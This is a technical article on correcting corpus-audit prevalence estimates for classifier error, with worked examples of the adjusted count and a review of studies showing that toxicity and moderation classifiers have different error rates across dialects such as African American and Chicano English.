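# Correcting corpus prevalence estimates when classifier error rates differ across dialects and communities

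## What a corpus audit counts and how classifier errors distort the count

A training corpus is the text from which a developer builds a language model, including web pages, books, forum posts and, for the later stages of training, example conversations. Auditing a corpus for values or ideology means measuring how much of that text expresses some attitude, such as a political leaning, contempt for a group of people or a concern for justice. The result is normally a percentage. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) audited three datasets that developers use to adjust a model's behaviour after its main training, and sorted the texts under seven values. Of the texts they read by hand, 36.96% fell under information seeking and 3.12% under justice and human or animal rights.

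Five researchers labelled 6,501 of the roughly 410,000 texts in the three datasets by hand. They used those labels to train a classifier, a program that assigns each document to a category, and ran it over all of the texts. Other auditors skip training and prompt a large language model with a definition of the category.

Audits use machines to label documents because corpora are too large to label by hand. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined a 4.05-terabyte corpus for political leaning. They could not process all of it even by machine, so they drew a random sample, kept about 474,000 English documents, and had two language models label them.

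Auditors could instead skip the classifier and have people label a random sample of the corpus. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025), which compares ways of using language models in text analysis, states that this gives an unbiased estimate if the written definition of the category is complete, but that it is extremely slow and expensive. If 1% of documents belong to a category, people would need to read about 38,000 documents to estimate that share to within a tenth of a percentage point with 95% confidence. They would have to repeat that work for each dialect to get the same precision.

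Sometimes an auditor can classify pages by publisher, without judging the text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) does this to measure how much state media is in FineWeb, a large web corpus. The measured share also depends heavily on what counts as a document. The paper's collection holds 118 million articles as they appear in the corpus, but 58 million after duplicates across the whole corpus are removed. The publisher's name is a poor guide to values and attitudes because one newspaper prints editorials on both sides of a question. To measure those, a person or a classifier has to read the page.

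### Shares of documents, not labels for each one

An auditor labels documents to estimate one number for the whole corpus, so the label on any single document matters only through its effect on that number. Computer scientists call this task quantification, and epidemiologists call it prevalence estimation. *Learning to Quantify* (Esuli, Fabris and colleagues, 2023), a textbook on the task, uses two customer surveys to show how it differs from classification. A phone company wants to know which customers are about to leave so that it can ring them with a better offer, which requires classifying each customer. A fast-food company wants to know only how many people like onions in their cheeseburgers. This is quantification, in which, as the book puts it, "individuals do not matter".

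A corpus auditor, like the fast-food company, needs to know how common a category is across all the documents. A developer who wants to delete the offending documents is more like the phone company and needs to identify each one, but may well use the same classifier. Most of the available tools were built for the developer's kind of task. Hopkins and King (2010), in *A Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science*, observed that computer scientists had optimised most automated methods for labelling single documents, while social scientists wanted generalisations about the whole population of documents.

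An imperfect classifier can be good at classifying individual documents and still miscount how many belong to a category. *An Improved Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science*, by Jerzak, King and Strezhnev, illustrates this with spam filters. People mind losing a real message much more than seeing some spam, so engineers tune the filter to let doubtful messages through. That is the right choice for an inbox, but it makes the proportion of mail in the spam folder a biased estimate of the proportion of mail that is spam.

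### The counting equation

The bias has an exact form, and a few definitions are enough to derive it.

The *prevalence*, written π, is the true share of documents in a corpus, or in one group of documents, that belong to the category. The *raw count*, written q, is the share that the classifier puts in the category, before any correction. The auditor observes q and wants to estimate π.

Two rates connect a category's true prevalence to the share of documents the classifier flags. The *true-positive rate*, s, also called recall or sensitivity, is the share of documents in the category that the classifier flags. The *false-positive rate*, f, is the share of documents outside the category that it flags. A perfect classifier has s = 1 and f = 0.

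The auditor can't calculate s and f from the classifier's output alone, because both depend on which documents truly belong. To estimate them, the auditor needs a *validation set* of documents that have both a human label and a classifier label. The auditor treats the human label, called the *reference label*, as the truth when calculating the rates. It can still be wrong, since people disagree about what a text expresses and can misread writing from outside their own community.

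Now take a corpus of N documents. Of these, πN belong to the category, and the classifier flags a fraction s of them, which makes sπN correct flags. The other (1 − π)N documents do not belong, and the classifier flags a fraction f of them, which makes f(1 − π)N false alarms. The raw count is the sum of the two divided by N:

q = sπ + f(1 − π)

The share flagged equals the true share π times the true-positive rate s, plus the rest of the corpus times the false-positive rate f. *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (Schumacher, Strohmaier and Lemmerich, 2021) gives the same equation in other symbols, and solving it for π yields the standard correction. The equation requires no assumptions as long as s and f are the classifier's actual rates in this corpus.

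Subtracting π from both sides gives the error of the raw count:

q − π = f(1 − π) − (1 − s)π

The first term on the right is the false alarms and the second is the misses, both as shares of the corpus. The raw count is therefore right whenever false alarms and misses are equal in number, however many there are. A classifier that makes fewer mistakes can thus give a worse count. Esuli and colleagues compare a classifier that makes 10 false alarms and 10 misses with one that makes 8 false alarms and 10 misses on the same documents. The second is better by the usual measures of classification, but its count is two too low, while the first classifier's count is exactly right.

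### A rare category

The attitudes that auditors most want to measure tend to be rare, and with rare categories false alarms easily swamp the count. Suppose that 1% of documents express some attitude, and that the classifier has s = 0.9 and f = 2%. In a corpus of 100,000 documents the numbers come out like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truly in the category | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
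| Truly outside it | 1,980 | 97,020 | 99,000 |
| Total | 2,880 | 97,120 | 100,000 |

The raw count is 2.88%, nearly three times the true figure, even though the classifier is good by ordinary standards. It finds 90% of the documents in the category, wrongly flags only 2% of the others, and labels 97.92% of all documents correctly. The count is too high because documents outside the category outnumber those inside by 99 to 1, so the classifier flags more documents wrongly (1,980) than correctly (900). More than two thirds of the flagged documents are false positives.

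Accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, does not reveal this. A program that flags nothing would be 99% accurate here, better than the classifier, and would report a prevalence of zero. Jerzak and colleagues give a real example from political science, where the rule "war never occurs" is over 99% accurate at classifying whether a pair of countries is at war in a given year.

Reading more documents does not help either. With a random sample as large as Ceron and colleagues', about 474,000 documents, the usual 95% margin of error around a raw count of 2.88% is about 0.05 percentage points. The auditor would publish an interval from 2.83% to 2.93%, which is narrow but well above 1%.

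How far off the count is, and in which direction, depends on the prevalence itself. The same classifier, with the same s and f, gives:

| True prevalence (π) | Raw count (q) |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 2.00% |
| 1% | 2.88% |
| 2% | 3.76% |
| 5% | 6.40% |
| 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 50% | 46.0% |

Even a corpus with no such document in it gets a raw count of 2%. The errors also distort comparisons between corpora. A corpus with a prevalence of 2% has twice the prevalence of one at 1%, but its raw count is less than a third higher. At a prevalence of 16.7%, false alarms and misses balance, and above that point the classifier undercounts. An auditor who tested it on a validation set with about that share of positives would get the right count and might conclude that no correction was necessary. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), an audit of language models as annotators for social science, warns of prevalence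 figures that look accurate only because the errors behind them offset each other.

Raw counts of rare categories do not always run high. Standard training methods often make them too low, because a classifier can reduce its total number of mistakes by favouring the common category. Esuli and colleagues cite an experiment on 5,148 test sets in which a conventional classifier made, on average, only 0.109 misses per false alarm for the larger category. Those false alarms were documents from the smaller category that were left out of its count. Developers can counteract this, for instance by giving rare categories extra weight in training, as the *Value Imprint* team did. The balance between misses and false alarms then depends on the strength of the adjustment. Without measured values of s and f, an auditor cannot tell whether a raw count is too high or too low.

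The *Value Imprint* figures show how little a single accuracy score reveals about the error in any one category's count. When people checked 500 of the classifier's labels, 84% were correct, so about 80 were wrong. If justice and rights made up 3.12% of those texts, as it did of the hand-labelled ones, about 16 of the 500 would belong in that category. Depending on where they fell, the 80 errors could double the category's count or reduce it to zero.

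### Whose documents

The single values of s and f used so far are averages over all the documents in a corpus, and different people wrote those documents.

African American English is the best-studied case. The Linguistic Society of America's *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997) describes it as "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties". For example, the uninflected *be* in "she be singing" marks something she does habitually, a distinction for which standard English has no separate verb form. Such grammar doesn't indicate whether a text is hostile, conservative or concerned with justice. But a classifier learns from its training data, and if few of the examples used this grammar, or if annotators misjudged the ones that did, it may respond to a sentence's form rather than its content.

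Researchers can isolate the effect of dialect by writing the same message in both varieties. Törnberg (2026) did this in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* and found that 18 of 19 language models rated the African American versions as more toxic. If toxicity depends only on what a message conveys, one of the labels is wrong whenever the two versions are labeled differently.

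Here, a *group* is any set of documents that share a dialect, community or other origin, and for which the classifier may have its own s and f. Communities can be regional, religious or political, and they matter because their vocabularies differ even where their grammar does not. "Liberal" usually describes someone on the left in the United States, but often means a supporter of free markets in Europe. A church bulletin that announces a "crusade" may be advertising a week of evangelistic meetings. Ceron and colleagues found that left-leaning political texts focused on subjects such as renewable energy and affordable housing, and right-leaning ones on taxation, Christianity and gun laws. A classifier could therefore learn to infer a document's leaning from its subject and misclassify documents that discuss that subject from the other side.

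Some words are hostile in one community and friendly in another. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, discuss a published set of test sentences for hate-speech detectors, some of which contain slurs that members of the targeted group use among themselves in solidarity. Four detectors classified only about 18% to 40% of these harmless sentences correctly, so f was between about 60% and 82%. The same detectors classified harmless swearing almost perfectly. Experts wrote the sentences to be difficult, so these are not the rates to expect in ordinary text from any community, but they show that a classifier's f can be very low on one kind of writing and very high on another.

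The counting equation still holds within each group, with that group's own π, s and f. But the auditor usually has only one s and one f, estimated from a validation set whose writers may be mostly journalists or mostly speakers of standard English. The corpus has a different mix of writers, and that mix is often unknown. The problem is to determine what anyone can claim about a corpus when s and f differ across its groups.

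## The standard correction and the assumption it rests on

An auditor who knows s and f has only one unknown left in the counting equation. Rearranging q = sπ + f(1 − π) gives

π = (q − f)/(s − f)

This estimate is the *adjusted count*. Subtracting f removes the flags that the classifier would raise in a corpus with no members of the category. Dividing by s − f is needed because each extra percentage point of true prevalence raises the raw count by only s − f points. With s = 0.9 and f = 0.02, the raw count of 2.88% from the earlier example becomes (0.0288 − 0.02)/0.88 = 0.01, which is the true 1%.

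The formula comes from disease screening, where health authorities estimate how many people are ill from a test that misses some patients and wrongly flags some healthy people. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen set out the estimator in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), and it is often named after them, although Esuli and colleagues trace it back at least to a 1966 paper by Gart and Buck. In machine learning, George Forman developed it in papers from 2005 and 2008. He called it the adjusted count and named the task quantification.

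The algebra is correct, but the formula requires the s and f of the corpus, and the auditor substitutes rates measured on a validation set, which may differ. If the validation documents are a random sample of the corpus, the two sets of rates differ only by chance. If the documents come from a published benchmark or another corpus, the auditor needs a reason to think the rates carry over.

The usual reason for expecting s and f to stay the same is an assumption called *prior shift*, or label shift. Tasche (2017), in *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift*, defines it as the case where the features of documents within each category follow the same distribution in the validation set and the corpus, so that only the category shares differ. Hostile documents in the corpus look like hostile documents in the validation set, and harmless ones look like harmless ones. A classifier that reads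 only the text will then flag the same fraction of each category in both sets, so s and f don't change. The adjusted count needs only these two rates to be the same in both sets, which could happen by chance even if the documents changed.

Under prior shift, the adjusted count is Fisher consistent, meaning it would be exactly right if the auditor could observe both populations in full. Tasche treats this as a minimum requirement. Fisher consistency does not indicate how large the error is in a sample of a given size, and it may not hold under other kinds of shift.

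### Several categories

With more than two categories, a *misclassification matrix*, M, takes the place of s and f. It gives, for each true category, the probability of each classifier output. Suppose an auditor sorts documents into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral, and the validation set yields these probabilities:

| Classifier's label | Truly left | Truly right | Truly neutral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
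| Left | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Right | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| Neutral | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.94 |

Each column sums to one because the classifier gives every document exactly one label. If π is the list of true shares and p is the list of shares the classifier reports, the counting equation becomes p = Mπ. In a corpus that is 10% left, 5% right and 85% neutral, the reported left share is 0.80 × 10% + 0.10 × 5% + 0.04 × 85% = 11.9%. The reported right and neutral shares are 5.7% and 82.4%.

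The auditor sees only the reported shares and has to run the calculation backwards: π = M⁻¹p. By hand, the quickest way is to replace the neutral share with one minus the other two, which leaves two equations:

0.76 π(left) + 0.06 π(right) = 0.119 − 0.04 = 0.079

0.03 π(left) + 0.68 π(right) = 0.057 − 0.02 = 0.037

The solution is 10% left, 5% right and 85% neutral. This works as long as the matrix has an inverse. If two columns were identical, the classifier would be treating two categories alike, and the correction could not recover the share of each.

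In a second example, the classifier reports 8% left, 1.5% right and 90.5% neutral. The same equations give 5.3% left, −1.0% right and 95.6% neutral. The right-leaning share is negative because, according to the matrix M, the classifier labels at least 2% of documents of any kind as right-leaning, so no corpus with these error rates could produce a reported share of 1.5%. Either M is inaccurate because the validation set was small, or the error rates in this corpus are different. An auditor should investigate which explanation applies before replacing the negative estimate, and should publish both the negative estimate and its replacement.

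The common repair is to set negative values to zero and rescale the rest to sum to one, which turns 5.3%, −1.0% and 95.6% into 5.3%, 0% and 94.7%. Esuli and colleagues call this clipping hard to justify and warn that it can seriously bias the result when the values are far outside the valid range. They suggest a softmax, which raises *e* to the power of each estimate and divides by the total. Applied directly to shares, a softmax is much worse than clipping. It would turn the same estimates into 22.7%, 21.3% and 56.0%, and it would distort a good estimate just as badly.

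A better-founded repair considers only lists of shares that are non-negative and sum to one. Schumacher and colleagues describe a version that uses constrained least squares, which chooses the list π that minimizes the sum of squared differences between Mπ and the observed p. In the example, this gives 4.8% left, 0% right and 95.2% neutral. The left share changes too because the method refits all the categories together.

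If every column of M sums to one, the inverted solution also sums to one, even when some of its entries are negative. If the corrected shares do not sum to one, the auditor has usually corrected each category separately, as a yes-or-no question. Suppose the validation set held equal numbers of left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral documents. The classifier labels 7% of the documents that are not left-leaning as left, the average of 10% and 4%. Using 7% as f for the first corpus gives a left share of (0.119 − 0.07)/(0.80 − 0.07) = 6.7%. The same procedure gives 3.3% for right and 84.8% for neutral, for a total of 94.9%. These estimates are wrong even though the matrix is exactly right, because the documents that are not left-leaning are mostly neutral in the corpus but half right-leaning in the validation set.

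### When s and f are close together

If s and f are known exactly, the correction multiplies any sampling error in the raw count by 1/(s − f). With f = 0.02, this factor is 1.14 when s = 0.9 and 12.5 when s = 0.10.

The rates themselves come from a sample too. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the large-sample variance for the case where the validation set is a random draw from the same pool as the unlabelled documents. For n unlabelled and m validation documents it amounts to

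variance ≈ [ q(1 − q)/n + ((1 − π)f(1 − f) + πs(1 − s))/m ] / (s − f)²

In the earlier rare-category example, π = 1%, with 474,000 classified documents and 1,000 validation documents. The first term is negligible. The second gives a standard error of 0.51 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0% to 2%. Almost all of that width comes from uncertainty about the false-positive rate f. An error of half a point in f moves the estimate by more than half a point, and the estimate is only one point.

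Ignoring the classifier and reporting the share of members among those 1,000 documents would have given a standard error of 0.31 points. For a category this rare, the adjusted count is a poor use of a random sample from the corpus. Chen and colleagues also prove that prediction-powered inference, a later method that corrects the average gap between human and machine labels, has a smaller large-sample variance than the adjusted count in this setting. The adjusted count is more useful when one existing validation set must be used for many corpora that nobody will label again. The correction then depends on the classifier's error rates being the same in those corpora as in the validation set.

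*AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026), a benchmark of how often 17 language models give authoritarian answers, shows how wide the intervals can get. The classified texts were model responses, but the counting problem is the same. For open-ended answers to survey statements, three language models served as judges, and a response counted as authoritarian only if all three judged it so. Against 200 hand-labelled responses, this panel had s = 0.38 and f = 0.03, so it would flag only 38% of responses even if every one were authoritarian.

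Einwiller and colleagues applied the adjusted count and resampled both the labelled responses and the model outputs, so their intervals include the uncertainty in s and f. The corrected rate for one model, EuroLLM 9B, was 52.1%, with an interval from 33% to 100%. At s = 0.38 and f = 0.03, that corrected rate corresponds to a raw share of about 21%. If s were 0.25, the same raw share would give a corrected rate of 83%. The intervals are too wide to rank most of the models against each other, partly because the strict unanimity rule keeps f low but also makes s very low.

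Forman noticed the same problem with rare categories, where a classifier tuned for accuracy flags so few documents that s and f are both tiny and the denominator, s − f, is unstable. His remedy was to lower the score at which the classifier flags a document, which increases s − f but produces many more false alarms. One version picks the threshold where s − f is greatest. Another, called median sweep, calculates the adjusted count at every threshold and takes the median. Esuli and colleagues object that neither version brings the validation rates closer to the rates in the corpus. They are right. The remedy reduces the damage from random error in s and f, but it does not correct a systematic difference between the validation rates and the corpus rates.

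No threshold helps if the classifier flags nothing. With q = 0, the adjusted count is −f/(s − f), which is zero or below. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a food-ordering chatbot whose automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. The developers had set the gate to fail only on crashes and a few hard checks. For most defects, s and f were therefore both zero, so the formula reduces to 0/0 and the gate's output is consistent with any prevalence from 0% to 100%.

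When a classifier flags nothing in some dialect, either the attitude is absent there or the classifier does not recognise it. The zero count is informative only if the auditor has separate evidence that the classifier's sensitivity s is well above zero for that dialect.

Zhang and colleagues also calculate that if a gate flagged 10% of cases with a recall of about 0.2, true prevalence would be between 29% and 56%, depending on the exact recall and on a false-positive rate between 0% and 5%. This range illustrates the size of the problem and is not an estimate, because they did not measure the false-positive rate and measured recall on recurring patterns of defects instead of single conversations.

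### Using scores instead of labels

Most classifiers produce a score between 0 and 1 before they assign a label, and several correction methods use these scores. The methods differ in which quantities they take from the validation set and treat as fixed.

*Probabilistic adjusted count* replaces shares of flagged documents with average scores. If members of the category average 0.7 in the validation set, non-members average 0.1 and the corpus as a whole averages 0.13, the estimate is (0.13 − 0.1)/(0.7 − 0.1) = 5%. The method assumes that the average score within each category is the same in the corpus as in the validation set. Forman dismissed it because scores that are accurate probabilities on the validation set cannot remain accurate once prevalence changes. This objection is sound against simply averaging the scores but much weaker against the adjusted version, which doesn't need the scores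 to be probabilities. Esuli and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Fernandes Vaz and colleagues that the estimate remains Fisher consistent under prior shift whatever function of the text replaces the score.

Saerens and colleagues proposed another method in 2002, based on *expectation-maximisation*, a general procedure that alternates between guessing hidden labels and re-estimating the quantities that depend on them. For example, suppose half the validation documents belong to the category, and the classifier gives half of all validation documents a score of 0.9 and the rest a score of 0.1. These scores are accurate on the validation set, where 90% of the documents that score 0.9 and 10% of those that score 0.1 belong to the category. In the corpus, only 18% of documents score 0.9.

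1. Average the scores over the corpus: 0.18 × 0.9 + 0.82 × 0.1 = 24.4%.
2. Members are evidently rarer here than in the validation set, so every score is too high. Multiply each document's odds of membership by the ratio of the new prevalence odds to the old. A score of 0.9 becomes 0.74, and a score of 0.1 becomes 0.03.
3. Average the revised scores, which gives 16.2%, and go back to step 2 with that figure.

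The next round gives 13.2%, and the sequence settles at 10%. In the validation set, 90% of members and 10% of non-members score 0.9, so the adjusted count is also (0.18 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 10%. The two methods give the same estimate when only two scores are possible. With a full range of scores, expectation-maximisation uses more of the information, but it depends on the starting scores being accurate probabilities for the validation population. It also assumes that the whole distribution of scores within each category stays the same. Tasche shows that it too is Fisher consistent under prior shift.

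The 24.4% from step 1 is correct under a different assumption, that the *calibration curve* is the same in the corpus as in the validation set. This curve gives the share of documents at each score that truly belong. If the assumption holds, 90% of the documents scoring 0.9 are still members, and the average needs no revision.

Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, organise the methods around this choice. Prior shift means that documents within a category look the same in both places. Stable calibration means that a given score means the same thing in both places. When prevalence changes, the two can't both hold unless the classifier is perfect, and they pull the estimate in opposite directions:

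| Share of corpus scoring 0.9 | Estimate under prior shift | Estimate under stable calibration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% (as in the validation set) | 50% | 50% |
| 18% | 10% | 24.4% |
| 8% | −2.5%, clipped to 0% | 16.4% |
| 0% | −12.5%, clipped to 0% | 10% |

Assuming prior shift magnifies the change in the scores and may push the estimate out of range. Assuming stable calibration shrinks the change, and in this example the estimate can never fall below 10%, whatever the corpus contains. The scores alone cannot determine which assumption is right, because the 18% figure is consistent with both.

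Wu and Resnick suggest choosing an assumption by asking whether the category produces the text or the text produces the category. Someone who recommends a product forms the opinion before writing the review, so the category produces the text. It is then reasonable to expect recommending reviews to look alike from one month to the next while their number changes, which is the setting for prior shift. Whether other users find the review helpful depends on what they read in it, so the text produces the category, and the link from text to category should be stable.

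Even then the calibration curve may change, because two very different kinds of text can get the same score. If one kind becomes more common in the corpus relative to the other, the share of texts at that score that readers label positive can change, even if readers label each text as they did before.

Audits for values and attitudes include both kinds of category. Whether the author supports a party is a fact about the writer that shapes the text, which suggests prior shift. Whether an annotator would call a text contemptuous depends on a reader's reaction to it, which suggests stable calibration. Many definitions in use mix the two. Both assumptions fail if the corpus and the validation set draw on different communities that write differently within the same category.

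The choice of assumption matters less when the classifier is stronger. If the two scores in the example were 0.99 and 0.01, a corpus with 10% members would give 10% under prior shift and 11.6% under stable calibration, so the gap would shrink from more than fourteen points to under two. Wu and Resnick found the same pattern in simulations. They also used a calibration from August 2021 to estimate how many comments on news topics were toxic in each week of 2022. For every platform and week, they got a range of estimates, depending on the method. Publishing such a range is an easy precaution, though it covers only the assumptions the auditor tried.

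### How the methods compare in tests

Schumacher and colleagues ran 24 methods on 40 datasets, varying the amount of shift between training and test data, for a total of more than five million runs. No method was best in every setting. For yes-or-no categories, the leading methods included median sweep and a family of methods that match the whole distribution of scores. For several categories, they included the probabilistic adjusted count in its matrix form, expectation-maximisation and the method of Hopkins and King. Splitting the problem into separate yes-or-no questions worked poorly, even with methods that did well on a single yes-or-no question. Errors were larger with several categories than with two. Classifiers trained specifically for counting did worse on average than ordinary classifiers whose results were corrected afterwards.

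The comparison assumes that documents within a category look the same in training and test data. Its rankings are therefore a guide to which method best handles changes in category shares, but not to which method still works when error rates change.

### An assumption stated in print

Researchers now routinely use the adjusted count to correct language models that act as judges. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the assumption more openly than most. To estimate how often two reviewers of the same scientific paper make the same criticism, they had a language model judge whether the comments in each of 65,704 pairs were similar. On 164 hand-labelled pairs, the model recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of the other 94, so s = 0.871 and f = 0.032.

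For pairs of comments by two different AI reviewers, the correction barely changed the figure, from 20.7% to 20.9%. For pairs by two different human reviewers, it nearly halved the figure, from 6.0% to 3.4% (interval 0% to 7.7%). The corrected overlap between AI reviewers was about six times that between human reviewers.

But the 164 labelled pairs included no pair of two human comments. Kim and colleagues assumed the judge's error rates would transfer to such pairs, which they call "a plausible but untested assumption". The corrected overlap between humans is very sensitive to this assumption. If the judge wrongly matched human comments at a rate of 5 in 94 instead of 3 in 94, the corrected overlap would be 0.8%. At 1 in 94, it would be 5.7%. AI reviewers would still overlap more than humans in either case, but the factor could be anywhere from under four to about 25, instead of six.

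## Checking whether error rates differ between groups

Comparing how often the classifier flags each dialect can't settle whether s and f differ between them. A group's flag rate is q = sπ + f(1 − π), which rises when the classifier makes more false alarms and also when more of the group's documents truly belong to the category.

Flag rates alone cannot show whether error rates differ between groups. The classifier from the rare-category example, with s = 0.9 and f = 2%, flags 2.88% of documents in a group where prevalence is 1%. Suppose it flags 6.40% in a second group. The error rates could be the same and prevalence there 5%, or prevalence could be 1% in both groups and f about 5.6% in the second. Intermediate combinations of prevalence and f would also produce 6.40%. Equal flag rates are no more informative. If the second group had a prevalence of 2%, s = 0.5 and f = 1.9%, the classifier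 would flag about 2.9% of its documents, nearly the same as in the first group, even though prevalence was twice as high and the classifier missed half of the documents in the category.

In 2019, Sap and colleagues reported that classifiers trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found a gap in the same direction that year with classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets.

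Treating a gap in flag rates as classifier error requires an assumption about how often each group writes toxic language. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) later ran a classifier on about 12,000 tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey. It flagged 12.61% of the tweets by African American authors and 7.24% of those by white authors. To treat this gap as evidence of bias, they assume in a footnote that authors of all races are equally likely to write toxic language. That may be true, but these tweets had no toxicity labels with which to check it.

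In the same paper, the two kinds of gap moved in opposite directions after Zhou and colleagues retrained the classifier on only the hardest third of its training examples. The false-positive rate on a separate, labelled set of African American English tweets fell from 16.84% to 13.71%, while the ratio between the flag rates for Black and white authors rose slightly, from 1.74 to 1.84. Someone who checked only the flag rates would have concluded that the retraining had not helped.

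The same ambiguity affects political comparisons. *Mapping Election Toxicity on Social Media across Issue, Ideology, and Psychosocial Dimensions* (2026) reports that right-leaning posts were more often toxic than left-leaning ones on most campaign issues. That difference may be real, but a classifier that too readily labels posts containing some right-wing vocabulary as toxic would produce the same result.

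An auditor has to fix or observe π to separate the two explanations. The flag rate equals f if every test document is harmless (π = 0), and s if every one belongs to the category (π = 1). If the test consists of the same messages written in two dialects, π is the same for both even if it is unknown, so any difference in flag rates must come from s or f. If people label a sample of real documents from each group, the auditor can calculate π, s and f, but only as accurately as those people can judge the documents.

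### The same message in two dialects

Törnberg's dialect experiment used 35 constructed pairs of texts (15 of self-introductions and 20 of messages). The African American version in each pair had features such as habitual *be*, omitted forms of "to be" and double negatives. Nineteen language models answered yes-or-no questions about every text.

The share of texts that the models called professional in tone was 77.4 percentage points lower for the African American versions, averaged over all models. The gap ranged from 14.5 to 98.8 points across models. The share they called toxic was 9.1 points higher and the share they called angry 15.3 points higher.

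The toxicity and anger questions used only the 20 messages, so a gap of 9.1 points amounts to fewer than two messages with a changed label. Each model answered every question 50 times, but repeated answers about one message reveal little about other messages. Individually, only 9 of the 19 models had a statistically significant gap for anger. All 19 gaps were in the same direction, but the models read the same 20 messages, so one oddly worded pair could have pushed them all that way. The results are good evidence that dialect alone can change a label, but a poor basis for estimating how often it does so in a corpus.

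Both versions of a message plausibly deserve the same toxicity label, but whether they deserve the same label for professional tone depends on how it is defined. This makes the gap in professional tone, the largest in the experiment, also the hardest to classify as error. Törnberg argues that nothing in the linguistics of the dialect justifies the lower ratings, but an auditor whose written definition of professional tone includes standard English would count much of the gap as correct labelling.

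Matched texts with known labels can show s and f separately. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, tested filters that screen requests to image generators. They collected 2,216 toxic prompts from a benchmark and made 2,400 harmless ones from photo captions, then had GPT-5.4 rewrite each prompt in five dialects of English. Three text filters flagged the following percentages of the toxic prompts (s) and the harmless ones (f):

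| Variety of English | NSFW-T, s | NSFW-T, f | LatentGuard, s | LatentGuard, f | OpenAI Moderation, s | OpenAI Moderation, f |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard American | 71.6 | 15.6 | 37.3 | 3.8 | 30.0 | 0.2 |
| African American | 88.1 | 32.4 | 52.4 | 8.1 | 26.9 | 0.1 |
| Chicano | 76.1 | 43.8 | 45.2 | 2.8 | 28.2 | 0.2 |
| Colloquial Singaporean | 74.1 | 21.3 | 41.9 | 8.6 | 28.5 | 0.3 |
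| Indian | 69.4 | 15.7 | 34.6 | 1.3 | 29.8 | 0.2 |
| Jamaican | 73.2 | 8.0 | 41.7 | 6.5 | 25.4 | 0.2 |

NSFW-T, an open-source classifier, had a false-positive rate of 15.58% on standard English, 32.37% on African American English and 43.75% on Chicano English. Its rate on Indian English was close to the standard English rate, and its rate on Jamaican English was almost half lower. LatentGuard, by contrast, produced fewer false positives on Chicano English than on standard English. The main difference for OpenAI's moderation service was that it missed more toxic prompts in dialect than in standard English, most of all in Jamaican and African American English. Kim, Choi and Kim found that its true-positive rate was also lower on Bavarian (24.14%) than on standard German (31.86%).

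The filters might have been reacting to unfamiliar text in general and not to dialect. Kim, Choi and Kim checked this by adding random typos to the standard prompts until a language encoder placed them as far from the originals as the dialect versions were. On NSFW-T, the typos changed f by less than half a point, so unfamiliar spelling doesn't explain the jump in f on Chicano English. On LatentGuard, the typos alone raised f by 2.5 to 5.2 points, about as much as any dialect did. That is too large an effect to call negligible, as Kim, Choi and Kim do for the typos overall.

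The translation is a weaker point, because no native speaker wrote or checked the dialect prompts. The team translated them back into standard English and, using automatic scorers, found little change in toxicity or meaning. But the team's own examples show that the model changed more than grammar. It turned "exhausted" into "tired as hell", and a skateboarder's "dynamic jump trick" into "a sick jump trick and stuff". A filter that responds to "hell" or "sick" is responding partly to how the model portrays speakers of the dialect.

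### Which harmless text

A group's f is an average over all of its harmless documents, but a test set contains only some kinds of them. Photo captions, for example, are easy to classify. OpenAI's service flagged only 5 of the 2,400 captions in standard English and between 2 and 6 in each dialect. With so few false alarms, we can learn little from the captions about whether the service's f differs by dialect on more heated text.

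Test sentences that resemble hate speech are at the other extreme. Sabadin and colleagues ran five openly available systems on harmless sentences of this kind in eleven languages, including sentences that quote hateful remarks to object to them. PolyGuard, a recent multilingual moderation model, flagged 60.7% of the English sentences. That figure is a poor estimate of its f on recipes or match reports. To measure f for a corpus, an auditor needs harmless documents from each group, with each kind of document in roughly the same proportion as in the corpus.

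Testing only on harmless text also leaves s unmeasured, which can reverse the conclusion about which group a system treats worst. Of the eleven languages, Hindi written in Latin script had the lowest rate of false alarms on the largest version of Qwen3Guard that Sabadin and colleagues tested, 19.9% compared with 26.2% for English, so its speakers fared best when judged by f alone. But the system missed 77.1% of the hateful Hindi sentences that contained no slurs or open insults, and only 8.6% of the English ones. Its false alarm rate for Hindi was low because it rarely flagged Hindi text, whether harmless or hateful.

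### Human labels within each group

Results from constructed sentences and translations may not hold for text that people wrote for their own purposes. Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, studied 875 tweets from Los Angeles, half of them dense in features of African American English, and had people label the emotions in each. For the dialect-dense tweets, they used only the labels of three African American annotators fluent in the dialect. This was a sensible precaution, since conservative raters in *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) judged posts in the dialect more offensive than other raters did.

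Measured against these labels, a widely used emotion classifier called SpanEmo had a false-positive rate for anger of 25% on the ordinary tweets and 60% on the dialect-dense ones. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because even if only half the tweets in each set were free of anger, the 95% margin of error on each rate would be under seven percentage points.

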